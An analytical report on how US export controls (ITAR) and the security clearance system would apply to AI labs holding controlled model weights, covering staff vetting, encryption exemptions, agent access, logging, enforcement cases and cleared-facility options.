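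According to Crowell & Moring's *Export Controls*, State said in 2011 that people who had given up a former citizenship would not need this screening. If the Canadian engineer worked in Toronto for a Canadian company that State had approved to receive the data, the company could probably give her access without another approval. Oddly, her former Chinese citizenship would probably still prevent her from getting access in San Francisco.

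State might not extend the rule in its present form. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Regulations to Be Amended*, the 2022 proposal would have deleted the sentence about nationality from section 126.18 because a release to a foreign person counts as an export to that person's country. The sentence was still in the section in June 2026.

Vetting could raise its own discrimination problems. A question about regular travel to China would flag far more Chinese Americans than other citizens, even if the lab asked everyone. The lab could defend the question more easily if it asked it only for jobs with dangerous access and looked at what each person's ties involved, since visiting elderly parents once a year is very different from taking a second salary from a Chinese AI company.

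Most frontier labs have their headquarters in California, where state law also complicates background checks. An employer that hires an outside firm to compile an investigative report on someone must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, obtain the person's written consent and let them request a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organisation that works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a company shouldn't show a counterintelligence assessment to the candidate. Sharing the report is dangerous if it reveals how investigators found a hidden connection. But secrecy makes errors harder to correct, and a researcher confused with someone of the same name could lose a job without learning why.

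### Help from the government under Memorandum 11

The federal government may take over some of this work. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued about a week before the letter to Anthropic, told defence, energy and intelligence officials to develop partnerships with willing companies within 120 days to help secure the most advanced AI. These partnerships may include "assisting with personnel vetting".

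Just Security suggests that the government could keep sensitive intelligence to itself and give the lab only a recommendation about access. That would reduce the conflict with California's rules, and the recommendation could draw on information that no private investigator could find, such as a candidate's contacts with a known intelligence officer. The article proposes that Congress override the state procedures for a small set of sensitive AI jobs and leave them in place for everyone else.

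The memorandum doesn't guarantee any of this. Vetting is only one of several permitted forms of help, and the text includes no standard for passing and no way to appeal. A favourable recommendation also wouldn't replace an export licence. The provision on partnerships doesn't give the State Department a role, so an intelligence agency could find a Chinese researcher trustworthy while ITAR's policy of denial still kept her from working on a listed model.

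### The security case for considering nationality

A lab has serious reasons to consider citizenship as well as conduct. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires citizens to support state intelligence work, and officials can pressure relatives who still live there. An American lab may also find it almost impossible to check someone's earlier life in China, so a clean report might mean only that the investigator could see very little. Even a small chance of such pressure deserves attention, because a single copied file could give away a model permanently.

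The case of Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen and former Google engineer, shows that the danger is real. Prosecutors charged him in 2024 with stealing confidential files about Google's AI computing systems while secretly working with Chinese technology companies, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. One case can't show how common such theft is, but it does support checking for undisclosed jobs and business interests, a check that might have exposed him whatever his immigration status.

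ITAR's test is a poor way to identify people vulnerable to foreign pressure. It would exclude the Canadian engineer even if she had cut every tie with China, but would allow access to a colleague with a Chinese passport, a green card and close family in Shanghai. Chinese officials could use that family to pressure the colleague, and could do the same to an American citizen with parents there. If foreign leverage is the concern, a lab needs to ask its staff about it directly, including those who are US persons.

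Excluding people can also create risks, because the 24 researchers in the imaginary group would still know what they learned before the listing. Some might take that knowledge to a competitor abroad if they could no longer do their jobs in the United States. According to Just Security, China recruits such researchers through state talent programmes. This argument is weaker for researchers who have other good work at the lab, and it doesn't justify giving anyone unrestricted access to weights.

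Graded vetting therefore looks better than excluding people by citizenship for most research jobs, and a stricter rule is easiest to justify for the few people who can copy the weights. The lab could also shrink that group. If only ten of its 200 researchers could copy the weights, it would have fewer people to investigate and a lower risk of theft, whatever the researchers' nationalities.

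## Storing and using controlled models

After deciding who may open the weights, a lab has to enforce that decision every time someone copies a file, restarts a server or asks the model a question. ITAR sets out registration and record-keeping duties in detail but leaves most technical protection to the company. It doesn't explicitly require specific cybersecurity measures, as Hogan Lovells' *US defense article and services trade regulator outlines expectations for global compliance* notes.

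### Registration and the empowered official

Registration is mostly paperwork. Under the rules in Lexaris' *22 CFR Part 122*, a senior officer who is a US person signs the form, certifies whether any director or senior officer has faced certain criminal charges, and discloses any foreign ownership or control. The lab must renew its registration every year, report a new director or senior officer within five days, and give 60 days' notice before selling ownership or control of any part of itself to a foreign person.

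Registration costs $3,000 in the first year. Later fees depend on how many approvals the State Department has granted: $4,000 for up to five, plus $1,100 for each additional one. If State approved all 42 licensable visa holders in the hypothetical research group, the lab would pay $44,700 the following year, a trivial amount for a frontier lab.

A business that produces only unclassified technical data doesn't have to register with the State Department. If the department treated model weights as technical data, a lab might claim this exemption, but it would gain little because an unregistered company can't get an export licence.

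The lab also needs an empowered official, the person who signs its licence applications. The definition on CustomsMobile requires that this person have independent authority to inquire into any aspect of a proposed export, check that it is legal, and refuse to sign without being penalised. At a lab, that could mean delaying a launch in a foreign data centre the night before it is announced.

ICPA's *ITAR Assessment Checklist* (2023) covers whether the company appointed the official by memo and filed the memo with its export records. The memo proves the appointment but not the official's independence. A list of exports the official had delayed or refused would be better evidence of that.

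### The technology control plan

DDTC recommends a technology control plan but doesn't generally require one. Baker McKenzie's *DDTC Issues ITAR Compliance Program Guidelines* says the December 2022 guidelines recommend a plan for organisations that hold technical data, and Clifford Chance's *ITAR Compliance Programs* (2022) says the recommendation also covers companies that employ foreign persons. According to Just Security, the Commerce Department's BIS looks for management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation in such a plan.

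The table shows the main working parts of a plan for a lab. The tests in the right-hand column are suggestions, not ITAR requirements.

| Part | What it does | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Marking | Labels controlled files so that staff recognise them and software can block transfers | A second reviewer labels a random sample the same way |
| Access groups | Limit each set of files to eligible people who need it | A test account with a foreign person's permissions can't open the files |
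| Logs | Record who opened, copied or sent what | Auditors make a known access and then find it in the log |
| Training | Teaches staff to spot controlled material and stop | Staff report a realistic but improper request for data |
| Record retention | Preserves licences, exemptions and details of transfers | The lab can produce the approval for a transfer made four years ago |
| Audit | Has someone outside the team check the other parts | The lab fixes each fault, and a repeat test confirms it |

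DDTC's *ITAR Compliance* slides (2022) recommend awareness training for most staff and in-depth training for specialists, with records of both. Attendance records don't show whether people follow the training, so the lab should also test what they do.

The record-keeping rule is stricter than ordinary engineering practice. A registered company must store its records so that any alteration leaves a trace of what changed, who changed it and when. It must be able to print the records and let DDTC, immigration or customs officers inspect them at any time, with staff available to locate them. The company must keep each record for five years after the licence expires. If a lab made a transfer on the first day of a four-year licence, it would have to keep the record for nine years, whereas many engineering teams delete their server logs after a few weeks.

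### When encryption keeps a transfer from being an export

Section 120.54 of ITAR allows a company to send or store technical data abroad without a licence if the data stays properly encrypted. The text on eCFR sets these conditions:

- The data is unclassified.
- It stays encrypted all the way from the sender's security boundary to the recipient's, and no third party gets the means to decrypt it.
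- The encryption meets the federal standard FIPS 140-2 or its successor, used according to government guidance, or is at least as strong as the widely used AES-128 cipher.
- The company doesn't send the data from a section 126.1 country such as China, or intentionally send it to or store it in one. Data that merely crosses such a country on the internet doesn't count as stored there.

The recipient must be the sender itself, a US person in the United States, or someone authorized to receive the data. Because the sender can be the recipient, a lab can keep an encrypted backup in Ireland. An Irish technician who can access only the encrypted file has not received an export.

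In 2019, the State Department refused companies' requests to read these conditions more loosely. They had asked it to accept a cloud provider's contractual promise not to store data in a prohibited country, and to let providers briefly decrypt data in transit for virus scans. The department also warned that if an unauthorized person later decrypts the data, the original transmission counts as an export. An encrypted drive carried in a suitcase, however, qualifies just as an upload does.

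The provision covers sending, taking and storing a model, but not running it. A chip runs a model by multiplying numbers by the weights, so it needs the weights unencrypted. Under the definition in CustomsMobile's *Release*, decrypting technical data abroad is a release, even if an American does it and nobody looks at the result.

Some modern chips decrypt a model only inside protected hardware that even the data centre's staff can't read. That makes theft harder, but the weights still exist unencrypted abroad, so the lab would probably still need a licence. Methods for computing on data while it stays encrypted have been far too slow for models of this size.

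Section 120.54 covers encrypted "technical data", while Commerce's parallel provision covers "technology" and "software". If State listed weights as a defense article in their own right, section 120.54 might not clearly apply to them, and a lab could need a licence even for its Irish backup. State could prevent this by adding a note to the new entry.

### One set of weights, from Texas to Frankfurt

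Suppose State has added such a note, and a lab finishes training a controlled model in Texas. The model has a trillion parameters stored in two bytes each, so its weights take up two terabytes. An export could occur at any of these stops:

1. **The training cluster in Texas.** Moving checkpoints between the lab's American data centres is not an export. An export could occur if an unlicensed foreign engineer opened a checkpoint and learned technical data from it.
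2. **The backup in Ireland.** If the lab encrypts the file in Texas and keeps the keys there, the upload is not an export. If the cloud provider manages the keys, a third party has the means to decrypt the file, and the upload is an export.
3. **The inference server in Virginia.** This is the machine that runs the model for users. Decrypting the weights there exports nothing, because it happens in the United States. But a server that crashes may save the contents of its memory to a file, and sending that file to a chip maker's support team abroad could export the weights in it.
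4. **The researcher's notebook in California.** A notebook, in this sense, is a web page where a researcher runs code and keeps the results. An American loads part of the model to study it and shares the page with a French colleague who has no licence. If the saved results contain technical data, opening the page is an export to France.
5. **The cloud region in Frankfurt.** The lab wants to serve European customers from a nearby data centre. Sending the encrypted weights to Frankfurt is not an export, but decrypting them there to run the model is.

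The exemption for employees travelling abroad (eCFR, section 125.4(b)(9)) could let the researcher take her laptop to a conference in Paris. She must take precautions such as encryption and a secure connection, and only US persons or authorised foreign persons may use the data. She must work directly for the American lab, not its French subsidiary. The exemption doesn't cover trips to countries listed in section 126.1.

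To use the same exemption for the Frankfurt server, a lab would have to show that only authorised people possess the data. That would be hard for a rented machine in a German company's building, even if only Americans held the keys. State expects most Americans to rely on the exemption when they decrypt technical data abroad, but the exemption doesn't cover defense services.

The lab could avoid the problem by serving Europe from Virginia. A message takes roughly a tenth of a second to cross the Atlantic and back, which hardly matters to someone chatting with a model. But a German hospital or ministry that insists on keeping its data in Europe might choose another provider whose weights ITAR doesn't control.

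### Administrators, contractors and shared code

System administrators can often open files that they have no reason to read. Kiteworks' *ITAR, AI Agents, and Controlled Technical Data* asserts that a foreign administrator's potential access is enough for a deemed export. ITAR's definition of release doesn't support this claim, because the foreign person has to learn or obtain something. Kiteworks cites no case for the claim, and it sells software for controlling such access.

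But ITAR's restrictions on sharing passwords have nearly the same effect. The State Department explained in 2019 that giving a foreign person a password to the data isn't itself an export, but doing so without authorization is a violation. If the administrator then uses the password to read the data, the company has committed a further violation, and National Law Review describes liability for such releases as strict.

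Many technology companies pass responsibility for their servers between offices around the world each day, so that an engineer in Dublin or Singapore handles faults that occur at night in California. A lab with controlled weights would have to end this practice for the affected machines, get licences for the foreign engineers, or set up the encryption keys so that engineers could restart a server without being able to read its contents.

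Contractors need the same checks. A maintenance firm incorporated in Delaware is a US person, but the technician it sends may not be. The lab therefore has to ask whether the people doing the work are US persons. A contract clause promising compliance won't undo a release to a foreign person.

Code repositories, which programmers use to share code, normally keep every earlier version. If an engineer adds the training settings for a listed model and deletes them an hour later, the settings remain in the history, and everyone who copies the repository gets them. The safest arrangement is to keep controlled code in a separate repository, which also leaves the rest of the code open to all staff. The lab should scan both repositories for passwords and keys, since a decryption key pasted into a shared script lets anyone who can read the script decrypt the weights.

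### Agents that read and move files

AI agents, which carry out tasks by using software on someone's behalf, make access harder to track. An agent is not a person and has no nationality, so Kiteworks's statement that ITAR applies to agents exactly as it does to human employees is misleading. When an agent on an American server reads a controlled file, no foreign person learns its contents. The export happens when the agent shows them to a foreign person or sends them to a machine abroad.

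A Brazilian researcher without a licence might ask the lab's agent why a training run failed. If the agent works under a shared account that can open every project folder, it could find a controlled memo on the failure and write her a clear summary. The lab would then have released technical data to her, even though she never opened the memo and the file log records only that the shared account did.

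Kiteworks is right that shared accounts are the weak point. It recommends checking each operation separately and recording which person authorised it. ITAR doesn't require records in that form, but without them the lab would struggle to reconstruct the Brazilian researcher's case.

An agent should therefore have no more access than the person it is working for, and any agent it calls should inherit the same limit. The lab also has to check where the results go. An agent working for an American may read the memo lawfully but then post its findings in a channel that 66 visa holders can see. Agents also move files quickly, so thousands of files may already have moved by the time a human reads a warning the next morning. For controlled folders, the system should block a doubtful transfer until someone approves it.

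### Why logs must cover prompts and answers

At a company that makes turbine blades, a log of who opened which drawing captures most of what an investigator needs. At an AI lab, a server may load the model's weights once in the morning and then answer 50,000 questions, so the file log has only one entry for the day. The log would show nothing unusual even if one of those answers explained how to adjust a listed missile's guidance system.

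Just Security recommends that labs log the inputs and outputs of their internal models, because those models can generate controlled information on demand. The logs would discourage misuse, help the lab find violations and provide the details for a voluntary disclosure. Prompts need logging too, because an employee may paste a controlled test procedure into a question, and an agent may then pass it on.

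These logs would contain technical data, so a lab couldn't let an unlicensed foreign security analyst read them freely, even if her job was to watch for misuse. The lab would need to store them separately, with their own access group, and perhaps show most analysts only the time, the user and a risk score.

Logging also can't prevent a release, since the user has read the answer by the time it is logged. To prevent releases, the lab needs a filter or a limit on who may query the model. With a full log, the lab can check the filter afterwards by having experts read a sample of the answers it allowed.

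### Export compliance and protection from theft

Security researchers instead start by asking how capable an attacker would have to be to steal the weights. The research organisation RAND proposed five security levels in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 3 should stop criminal gangs and ordinary insiders. Level 5 should stop the most capable states even when they make the theft a top priority. The SL5 Standard, written by a task force that aims to make level 5 achievable, proposes graduated vetting, monitoring and access controls, according to Just Security.

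Keeping few copies of the weights, giving few people access and recording what they do would reduce both theft and accidental exports. However, a lab could comply with ITAR and still be easy to steal from. For example, if all 134 US persons in the imaginary research group could copy the weights to a laptop, the lab would have exported nothing, but one bribed employee or stolen password could be enough for a thief to get the model.

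Limits on outgoing data matter much more for preventing theft than for complying with ITAR. Over a connection that carries one gigabit per second, a thief could copy two terabytes in about four and a half hours. If the lab limited the connection to one megabyte per second, the same theft would take 23 days, and the security team would have a good chance of noticing. ITAR sets no such limit, and a lab can violate it by sending a single page of technical data.

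A lab can also violate ITAR without making theft much easier. It might run its model in Frankfurt, on hardware that no one could realistically break into, without a licence to decrypt the weights there. Or it might keep the weights in a vault in Nevada and, without a licence, let a trusted Canadian engineer read a controlled test procedure on a locked screen.

The State Department's 2019 explanation excuses a company if a foreign intelligence service happens to collect its properly encrypted data in transit. A security team would still worry, because the spies could keep the file and look for the key later.

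American defense contractors already have separate duties for cybersecurity and export control. Crowell & Moring's *An ITAR-ly Critical Reminder of Cybersecurity Requirements* describes a case in which a whistleblower accused Swiss Automation of giving foreign persons technical data and emailing it unencrypted. The Justice Department's settlement dealt only with the cybersecurity terms of defense contracts and didn't mention ITAR violations. After GE Aerospace's ITAR settlement, Noggle (2026) asked in *Do GE's ITAR Violations Expose a CMMC Blind Spot?* whether the Pentagon's cybersecurity certification for contractors might miss export control failures.

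A lab would therefore need to test whether an ineligible employee could reach controlled data through ordinary work, and separately have skilled attackers try to steal the weights. Passing the first test would be only weak evidence that the lab could pass the second.

### How Boeing, RTX and others failed

Large defense companies with long experience of ITAR still make these mistakes. Boeing had hundreds of full-time trade compliance staff when it settled 199 alleged violations in February 2024, according to Clifford Chance's *Sky-High Penalty* (2024). Employees in China had downloaded technical data from the company's digital repository 25 times, including files on the F-15, F-18 and F-22 fighters. Defense Daily's *Boeing Agrees To $51 Million Settlement To Resolve Export Violations* reports that just three employees did this between 2013 and 2017. Foreign employees and contractors in 18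 other countries had accessed controlled data without authorisation 80 times.

In October 2019, Boeing told the State Department that data on the new Air Force One had reached employees of its Indian subsidiaries, and it promised corrective action. It failed to provide the training meant to prevent a recurrence, and by August 2020 it had to report the same problem at the same subsidiaries. Boeing settled without admitting or denying the charges.

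RTX, formerly Raytheon Technologies, settled about 750 export violations in August 2024. Breaking Defense's *State Department, RTX reach $200M settlement for export violations* describes several that involved laptops. In 2021, an employee went to St Petersburg with a laptop that held data on at least five military aircraft. The trip set off security alerts, but staff wrongly dismissed them as false alarms while the company was changing to a new security tool. Another employee tried to log in from a laptop in Iran. RTX's security team noticed and froze the laptop, but data on the B-2 bomber and F-22 fighter was already in the country on its hard drive.

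RTX's other failures began with misclassified data. WTTL's *RTX* reports that the company treated some ITAR data as subject to Commerce's looser rules, and that data on a military radar aircraft reached Chinese employees as a result. Good access groups can't prevent this, because the system enforces the wrong label.

The Precision Castparts case is the closest parallel to the situation in a lab's own offices. One of the company's subsidiaries lacked controls to keep technical data from foreign employees, according to JD Supra's *DDTC Fines Precision Castparts Corp. $3 Million for AECA and ITAR Violations*. The data concerned tools and wax patterns for casting turbine blades. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *$3 million penalty remedial actions required for export violations* lists the employees' countries as Bhutan, Burundi, El Salvador, Honduras, Mexico and Peru. The company paid a penalty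 even though none of these countries is an obvious military rival of the United States.

In the most recent of these cases, from August 2026, BAE Systems' American subsidiary settled 104 charges, 38 of them for exporting technical data to China (Lester, 2026, *BAE Systems' US subsidiary agrees $36 million ITAR settlement*). In its disclosures, the company blamed inadequate written procedures, inexperienced compliance staff and poor systems for tracking what the State Department had authorised.

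| Company | Violations | Penalty | Average per violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing, 2024 | 199 | $51 million | $256,000 |
| RTX, 2024 | About 750 | $200 million | $267,000 |
| Precision Castparts | 24 | $3 million | $125,000 |
| GE Aerospace, 2026 | 116 | $36 million | $310,000 |
| BAE Systems, Inc., 2026 | 104 | $36 million | $346,000 |

The averages are only a rough guide, because State has some choice in how it counts violations. The companies also don't pay the whole amount to the government. State let RTX and BAE spend half their penalties on improving compliance, and let Boeing spend $24 million of its $51 million penalty the same way. Boeing also had to appoint a compliance officer who reports to the chief executive, install an automated export system and undergo two outside audits.

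These companies kept enough records to find their mistakes, and they reported nearly all the violations themselves. The published cases therefore provide little information about companies that never looked for violations.

### Penalties and voluntary disclosure

The maximum civil penalty for most ITAR violations is $1,271,078 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater (US Department of State, *Department of State 2025 Civil Monetary Penalties Inflationary Adjustment*, 2025). The dollar figure normally rises each January, but it didn't in 2026 because a government shutdown prevented the collection of the inflation data (Vought, *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, 2026).

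For a lab, a maximum penalty based on the transaction's value could be far higher than the fixed amount. If a lab licensed controlled weights to a French company for $500 million without approval, the maximum for that violation would be $1 billion. An accidental release to an employee has no transaction value, so the fixed amount would probably apply. If 30 unlicensed employees opened the same weapons answer key, State could charge 30 violations, with a combined maximum of about $38 million. At the averages in the table, the lab would pay about $4 million to $10 million.

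Wilful violations are crimes under section 38 of the Arms Export Control Act, each punishable by up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. The State Department can also debar a company from ITAR exports. A debarred lab could keep serving Americans, but it couldn't get licences for its foreign researchers or overseas data centres.

Section 127.12 of ITAR sets out how to make a voluntary disclosure. The lab notifies DDTC immediately after it discovers a violation and then investigates. It has 60 days from that first notice to send a full account, unless DDTC grants more time. The account covers what happened and why, who was involved, which data they received, any relevant licences, and what the lab has done to prevent it from happening again. An empowered official or senior officer certifies that the account is true. The disclosure counts as voluntary only if DDTC receives it before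 the government learns of substantially the same facts from someone else and starts to inquire.

Voluntary disclosure can reduce a penalty but doesn't rule one out. Boeing and RTX voluntarily disclosed all their violations and still paid a combined $251 million. Clifford Chance reports that the State Department might have charged Boeing with more violations or sought a larger penalty if the company hadn't come forward and cooperated.

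The 60 days would be a short time for a lab with poor logs. Suppose a lab finds that an agent has had access to a controlled evaluation set for three months while answering questions from the whole research group. With a full record of prompts and answers, the lab could search for passages from the set and perhaps report that four foreign employees had seen technical data. With only a file log, it would know only that the agent had opened the set every day, and would have to tell DDTC that any of the 66 visa holders might have seen the contents.

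## When a lab would need cleared people and cleared buildings

A lab could follow ITAR for an unclassified model without any employee holding a security clearance. A clearance is the government's finding that a person may see classified information up to a stated level, such as Secret or Top Secret. If the government classified the model's weights, even an American engineer would have to stop working on them until she had a clearance, a job that required access, and an approved room to work in.

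ITAR and the security clearance system exclude different people, though people often confuse them because many defense contractors are subject to both. Green-card holders and refugees are US persons under ITAR, but normally only US citizens can hold a clearance. A non-citizen with rare skills can occasionally get a limited authorisation, which doesn't extend to Top Secret.

### What would bring classified information into a lab

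Under Executive Order 13526, the government may classify only information that it produced, owns or controls, or that others produced for it. Weights that a company trained with its own money and data would ordinarily fall outside the order, even if they were dangerous. Only an official with written authority can make the original classification decision, according to the eCFR.

A classified contract is the most likely reason a lab would need cleared people and buildings. Contractors must carry classification markings over to anything that restates classified information in a new form. If an agency paid a lab to train a model further on secret intelligence reports, the new weights might well count as a restatement, because a user could extract the reports' contents from the model.

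Test results can also create a need for clearances. Government testers can classify what they learn about a model, even one that anybody can use. A lab engineer who works with the model all day might then not be allowed to read the report on its most dangerous ability.

An invention secrecy order restricts information without necessarily classifying it. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office can order an applicant to keep an invention secret if a defense agency finds that disclosure would harm national security. Each order lasts up to a year, and the office can renew it. A lab that keeps a training method as a trade secret and never files for a patent avoids the risk of an order. If a lab did receive one, ITAR would also cover the contents of its application.

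Nuclear weapons information is the only kind of classified information that a lab might create by accident. The Atomic Energy Act restricts information about designing nuclear weapons or producing nuclear material from the moment it exists, unless the government has declassified it. Such information is legally termed Restricted Data and commonly called "born secret". If a model under test worked out an unpublished detail of a bomb's design, the transcript could be Restricted Data before any official had seen it, and an uncleared lab would have no lawful place to keep it.

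Courts have not settled how far this rule can bind private people who start from public sources. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material, so no higher court ruled on the question. A lab still has a strong reason to let the government run its most sensitive nuclear tests.

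### Getting a facility clearance

A company needs a facility clearance before its employees can see classified information on its behalf. Despite the name, the clearance covers the company and the people who control it, not a particular building. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) handles most of these clearances under part 117 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

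A lab can't apply for a facility clearance on its own. Under the eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, a government agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor the lab, and the lab must need classified access for a legitimate government purpose. Jones explains in *Getting a Facility Clearance* that wanting government background checks on staff isn't enough. A Munitions List entry for unclassified weights wouldn't be enough either.

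The process then has five parts:

1. **Documents.** The lab sends its ownership and governance papers within 20 days of DCSA's welcome email. DCSA returns 67% of packages as incomplete, often because the ownership chart doesn't show who ultimately controls the company. A lab with a nonprofit parent and several layers of investment funds would need to draw its chart carefully.
2. **Managers.** The senior manager, the facility security officer and the official responsible for insider threats must all get clearances. DCSA decides which other directors and executives need them, and the board can formally exclude the rest from classified information.
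3. **Foreign ownership.** DCSA examines whether foreign interests could influence the company.
4. **Rooms and networks.** A facility clearance doesn't let the lab store anything classified. DCSA must separately approve its safeguards and authorise each classified computer system.
5. **Inspection.** Defense Department guidance sets a general baseline of one security review every 12 or 18 months.

DCSA publishes average times for some of these steps but not for the facility clearance itself. Jones quotes the agency as saying it is "unable to provide a timeline due to many variables".

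| Step | Reported time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Facility clearance | Typically three to six months | Cooley GO, a law firm's guide |
| Secret clearance for one person | 197 days on average | DCSA figures in ClearanceJobs |
| Top Secret clearance for one person | 243 days on average | DCSA figures in ClearanceJobs |
| Authorisation of a classified computer system | 64 days on average | DCSA figures in ISOO's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026) |
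| Accreditation of a secure facility | 12 to 18 months | Industry representatives in the same minutes |

Some of these steps can overlap, but the law firm's estimate is still shorter than the average wait for a Top Secret clearance, so it would be optimistic for a lab whose managers had never held one. DCSA can shorten the wait by granting interim clearances, but a company has no right to one.

Delay is a bigger problem for most American applicants than refusal. The minutes record that 98% of clearance applications and reinvestigations end favourably. That figure may overstate a lab's chances, because employers tend to put forward people they expect to pass.

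A facility clearance also doesn't mean the company has been inspected recently. *Industrial Security* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, counts more than 12,500 cleared facilities but only about 4,600 security reviews in fiscal 2025. DCSA documented 815 security violations that year. According to Jones, the agency reached about half of the 9,370 facilities due an annual assessment.

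### Foreign investors and public shareholders

DCSA treats a company as under foreign ownership, control or influence if a foreign interest has the power, whether or not it has been used, to direct the company's management in a way that could expose classified information or harm classified work. The remedy depends mainly on how much control the foreign investor has.

| Investor's position | Usual remedy | What it changes |
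|---|---|---|
| Shares but no right to a board seat | Board resolution | The board identifies the investor and certifies that it can keep the investor away from classified information |
| A board seat, but Americans control the company | Security control agreement | At least one cleared American joins as an outside director; the company's access isn't limited |
| Effective ownership or control | Special security agreement | The owner keeps a minority voice on the board; the most sensitive information may need extra approval |
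| Effective ownership or control, with full access wanted | Proxy agreement or voting trust | Cleared Americans approved by the government vote the owner's shares |

DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements* illustrates the first remedy with a British national who owns 10% of a company's voting stock and can't appoint a director. Its example for the second is a Danish corporation with 25% and a board seat. If a Gulf state's investment fund owned 8% of a lab and had no board seat, DCSA would therefore probably ask for a board resolution. It might demand more if the fund could veto the board's decisions.

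Suppose a Japanese company bought 60% of the lab. Under a special security agreement, the lab might need a finding that its access to Top Secret information served the national interest. For Restricted Data, the Energy Department would also have to agree, which could delay the nuclear tests the lab wanted a clearance for. A proxy agreement would avoid that problem, but the Japanese company would give up nearly all control over the lab. It could keep the right to approve a few decisions, such as a merger or a bankruptcy filing. An investor who wanted only profits might accept this, but one who had bought the lab to steer its research probably wouldn't.

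Every remedy except a board resolution requires a technology control plan that DCSA has approved, whereas DDTC only recommends such a plan under ITAR. The lab must also form a security committee of its board and report to DCSA every year. These measures must not interfere with the lab's ITAR compliance, according to the eCFR.

A publicly traded lab can't know all its shareholders, and they change daily. Thousands of small foreign holdings matter much less than one large holder with a board seat, because DCSA is concerned with the power to direct the company. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, a foreign stake can need a remedy once it reaches 5%. American securities law generally requires investors to disclose holdings above 5% of a public company's voting shares, so a lab would usually learn about holdings that large.

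Foreign customers could cause more paperwork than foreign shareholders. DCSA also considers foreign income, debts and contracts, and its questionnaire covers agreements with foreign persons. Industry representatives complained in March 2026 that reporting these agreements took months of internal coordination, even for irrelevant commercial deals. A lab with business customers in 100 countries would have many agreements to report. It might put its government work in an American subsidiary, since DCSA assesses parents and subsidiaries separately. But if DCSA decided that the parent needed a clearance too, the parent's clearance would have to be at least as high as the subsidiary's.

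### How labs already separate open and classified work

*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes contract records showing that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all work with the US military. But the best-documented arrangements for keeping classified work separate come from the Energy Department.

In April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains US nuclear weapons, began testing whether Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet would reveal dangerous nuclear information. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Government experts asked the questions in that environment, so Anthropic's ordinary staff didn't need to see them.

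After a year of testing, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that distinguish weapons questions from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's team could receive. Anthropic used the list to build a safeguard classifier and tested it on hundreds of artificial prompts. The classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons questions and flagged none of the harmless ones. NNSA checked that the results matched the correct labels.

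This shows that people without access to the secrets can build a useful defence against leaking them. The test is weaker evidence about dangers missing from NNSA's list, because Anthropic generated the prompts from NNSA's examples. The classifier also had more difficulty with real conversations, wrongly flagging some discussions of Middle East news. Anthropic needed a second step, reviewing several flagged conversations together, to recognise these as harmless.

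Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, instead brought the model onto a classified network. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that OpenAI's o3 was running on Venado, a supercomputer it had moved to that network. Government scientists could then use o3 on classified problems without sending the problems to OpenAI. OpenAI also arranged for its researchers with security clearances to advise on the safety of nuclear security uses. If the model made a strange mistake in a classified calculation, those researchers might be the only OpenAI employees who could examine it.

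Combining the two kinds of work can create a new target for spies. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* warns that hackers looking for commercial AI secrets could also pick up intelligence about nuclear-related work if both were kept in the same place.

### A small cleared team

The lab could seek clearances for only a few people. In the hypothetical research group of 200, ten of the 92 citizens might be cleared and read classified results at a government site. The lab would need a facility clearance but no secure rooms of its own. About 40% of cleared facilities hold no classified material on site. An agency could also hire a few researchers as consultants and clear them under its own procedures.

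The other 190 people would keep their access to the model and lose only the explanation for some decisions. A cleared colleague might have to ask them to block a type of chemistry question without saying what the government's test had found. They could build the filter, but they would struggle to judge whether it covered the real danger or blocked too much. The ten cleared people would also become a bottleneck whenever several models needed testing at once.

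Anthropic's promise in June 2026 to provide dedicated staff and computing power for government testing would fit this layout. Much of that testing needs no clearance, so the lab could keep the cleared group small.

### A cleared evaluation site

A larger lab might build a separate site with its own classified network and perhaps 30 cleared staff. It would copy each new model to the site, run classified tests there, and keep the results there. Nobody would lose access to the ordinary version of the model, but all 108 non-citizens in the group would normally be ineligible to work at the site.

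If accreditation took the 12 to 18 months that industry reports, the lab might release several models before the site opened. After that, the lab could bring in new models fairly quickly, but getting information out would be slower. If an evaluation produced 5,000 transcripts and a reviewer needed five minutes to decide whether each was classified, the review would take one person 417 hours, or more than ten working weeks. The lab could release a short unclassified summary sooner, but an engineer trying to fix a fault often needs the exact prompt that caused it.

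Renting cleared facilities could be faster than building them. A pilot programme under the 2025 defense authorisation act lets small contractors and universities do classified work on a service provider's systems. A frontier lab might not qualify, though, because it is not a small contractor.

The site would also depend on continued government business. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) describes how quickly the Pentagon was moving that work elsewhere. DCSA can end a company's facility clearance when it no longer needs access to classified information, and the company must then return any classified material or dispose of it as instructed. A lab that lost its only classified customer could be left with an expensive, empty building.

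### A wholly cleared lab

If everyone in the research group needed a clearance, at most 92 of the 200 could stay. Under ITAR alone, 134 could stay on the first day and perhaps 176 after licensing. The difference on the first day is the 38 green-card holders and four refugees.

| Layout | People with classified access | People shut out of ordinary work on the model | Main delay |
|---|---|---|---|
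| Small cleared team | Up to 10 | None | Explaining findings to uncleared colleagues |
| Cleared evaluation site | Up to 30 | None | Building the site, then reviewing what leaves it |
| Wholly cleared lab | Up to 92 | At least 108 | Clearing everyone before they can work |

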